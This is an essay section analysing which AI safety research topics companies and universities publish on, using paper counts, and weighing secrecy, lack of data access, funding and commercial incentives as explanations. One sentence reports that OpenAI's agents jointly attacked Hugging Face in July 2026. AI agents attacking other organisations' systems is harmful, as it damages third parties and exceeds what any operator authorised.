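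Where a lab publishes can affect measures of its safety research as much as how safety is defined. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), Lennart Finke had a language model classify the titles of 59 research posts by OpenAI, 86 by Anthropic and 233 papers by Google DeepMind. The share devoted to safety was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at Google DeepMind and falling steadily at Anthropic. A reader of the LessWrong version pointed out that many of Anthropic's safety posts appear only on a separate alignment blog, which Finke had not searched. Anthropic's opening of that blog may explain some or all of the decline.

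### Do the gaps show a loss of independence?

Strauss and colleagues think that commercial incentives have shaped what companies study. Their evidence fits this, but it also fits several other explanations.

Companies may do research without publishing it, and biological weapons are the clearest example. Companies and governments regularly test models for dangerous biological knowledge, yet only three of the 2,328 conference papers were about it. For the year to November 2025, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) lists six papers on tests for biological and chemical weapons, compared with 34 on testing capabilities in general. Publishing the details could help someone build a weapon, so these low counts don't show that companies have lost interest in the subject.

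Secrecy for less good reasons can also distort the picture. Suppose a company carries out 20 studies of alignment and 20 of how its chatbot affects users, then publishes 18 of the alignment studies and two of the user studies. Outsiders who count its papers will conclude that 90% of its safety research is on alignment, when the true figure is half. Paper counts cannot show whether the company stopped its researchers from studying users or only from publishing the results. This difficulty is practical as well as logical, since Strauss and colleagues found that Google DeepMind published markedly fewer papers in 2024 than in 2023.

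A topic may also shrink because the research failed, as MIRI's private programme did, or disappear from safety counts because the research succeeded. *A genealogy of AI safety* found 25 preprints on human feedback and related methods in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025. Most of the 2025 preprints were probably just attempts to build better chatbots.

Companies might reasonably specialise in what only they can study, such as an unreleased model or the effects of their own training methods. This is a good reason for them to concentrate on alignment. By the same reasoning, one would expect them to publish more papers than universities on the effects of released models, because they have the records of what hundreds of millions of people ask their chatbots and what the chatbots reply. That makes their silence on the subject harder to excuse. Privacy explains part of the gap, and Strauss and colleagues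 excluded system cards, the reports that accompany new models, where companies do describe some tests of persuasion. Even so, the researchers' suspicion that companies avoid publicly studying harms they might be sued for seems fair.

Universities don't sell chatbots, yet only 6% of their papers dealt with high-risk uses, hardly more than the companies' 4%, which complicates the argument. Academics may follow the available grants, but the funding data offer only weak support for this. The genealogy found only about $1 million in grants specifically for interpretability, while preprints on the subject rose from 69 in 2021 to 657 in 2025. However, that sum excludes what Anthropic spent on its own interpretability team, whose results and tools many academics then used.

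Lack of access is a better explanation. Chesterman and Loy (2026), in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that universities find it increasingly hard to examine or reproduce proprietary systems. Studying whether a chatbot makes lonely people lonelier requires conversation records that its owner will not usually share, whereas academics who work on interpretability can readily download a model. If so, the companies influence the universities' agenda as well as their own, and the similarity between the two groups does not show that the companies are blameless.

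Strauss and colleagues also give a cause unrelated to profit. They trace both alignment and testing to the philosophy of existential risk, in which the model itself is the source of danger, however people use it. The companies may therefore have inherited from the movement their focus on models before release, which fits the history of Anthropic and of OpenAI's early safety team rather well.

The evidence against the companies is strongest on bias. Company researchers were studying it before the commercial race began but have since given it less attention, while university researchers carried on. A general change in technology or intellectual fashion should have affected both groups. Events at two companies also point the same way. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's team on the ethics of AI, lost her job in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models, though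 Google maintained that she had resigned. Microsoft dismissed its ethics and society team in 2023.

### Questions that grew and questions that shrank

| Question | What the counts show |
|---|---|
| **Grew** | |
| How to train models with human feedback | 25 preprints in 2021, 1,777 in 2025 |
| How models work internally | 69 preprints in 2021, 657 in 2025 |
| Whether models have dangerous abilities, deceive people or can be monitored | Almost no conference papers in the early years, 142 in total by 2026 |
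| **Shrank** | |
| What an ideal reasoner is, and how humanity should plan for AI | From 67% of recorded events in 2005–2013 to 6% since 2024 |
| Whether models are biased (at companies) | Now studied almost entirely by universities |
| How released models affect their users (at companies) | Some early work at OpenAI, then a shift to other topics |

Research on foundations and strategy has shrunk as a share of the field but stayed roughly the same size. It accounts for six of the nine events the genealogy records up to 2013 (67%) and about five of the 82 it records since 2024, not counting grants (6%). According to the genealogy, recent years are better documented than early ones.

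Foundational theory is neglected, perhaps wrongly, but it has hardly become "undone science", meaning research that people want but nobody with resources carries out. MIRI could pay for it and chose to cut it back. No company or donor is preventing the work, which anyone can still do without special equipment, and 27 of the conference papers were about it.

Research on bias only partly fits the definition. Many university researchers are willing to do it, but usually only on models that are already on the market.

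Research on interactions between AI systems has always been a small topic, and in 2024 mainly specialists asked for more of it. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face together in July 2026, a much wider public had reason to want it. The companies now have their own reasons to do this research, as Delaney and colleagues expected once agents became common, so it may soon be done.

The effects of released models on their users fit the definition best. Families have sued chatbot companies over harm to teenagers, so people clearly want answers, and the companies have the money and records to look for them. Some research does exist. In March 2025, the last month that Strauss and colleagues covered, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published research on emotional dependence on ChatGPT, including a four-week trial with nearly 1,000 people. The British institute's large study of political persuasion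 followed that December. But the ChatGPT research depended on OpenAI's willingness to take part, and the persuasion study was an experiment with recruited volunteers, so it cannot show how people are affected by talking to the same chatbot every night for a year.

Even less is known about products that other businesses build on a company's model. These products may lack the filters and instructions in the developer's own chatbot, and Strauss and colleagues found almost no published research on how many businesses add such protections or how well they work. Only four papers in their collection dealt with moderation and filtering. They propose that companies give accredited researchers access to records of how their systems behave in use, with safeguards for privacy and legal protection for both sides. They compare this to the reports that American banks must file on suspicious transactions,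 which the banks probably would not have shared voluntarily either.
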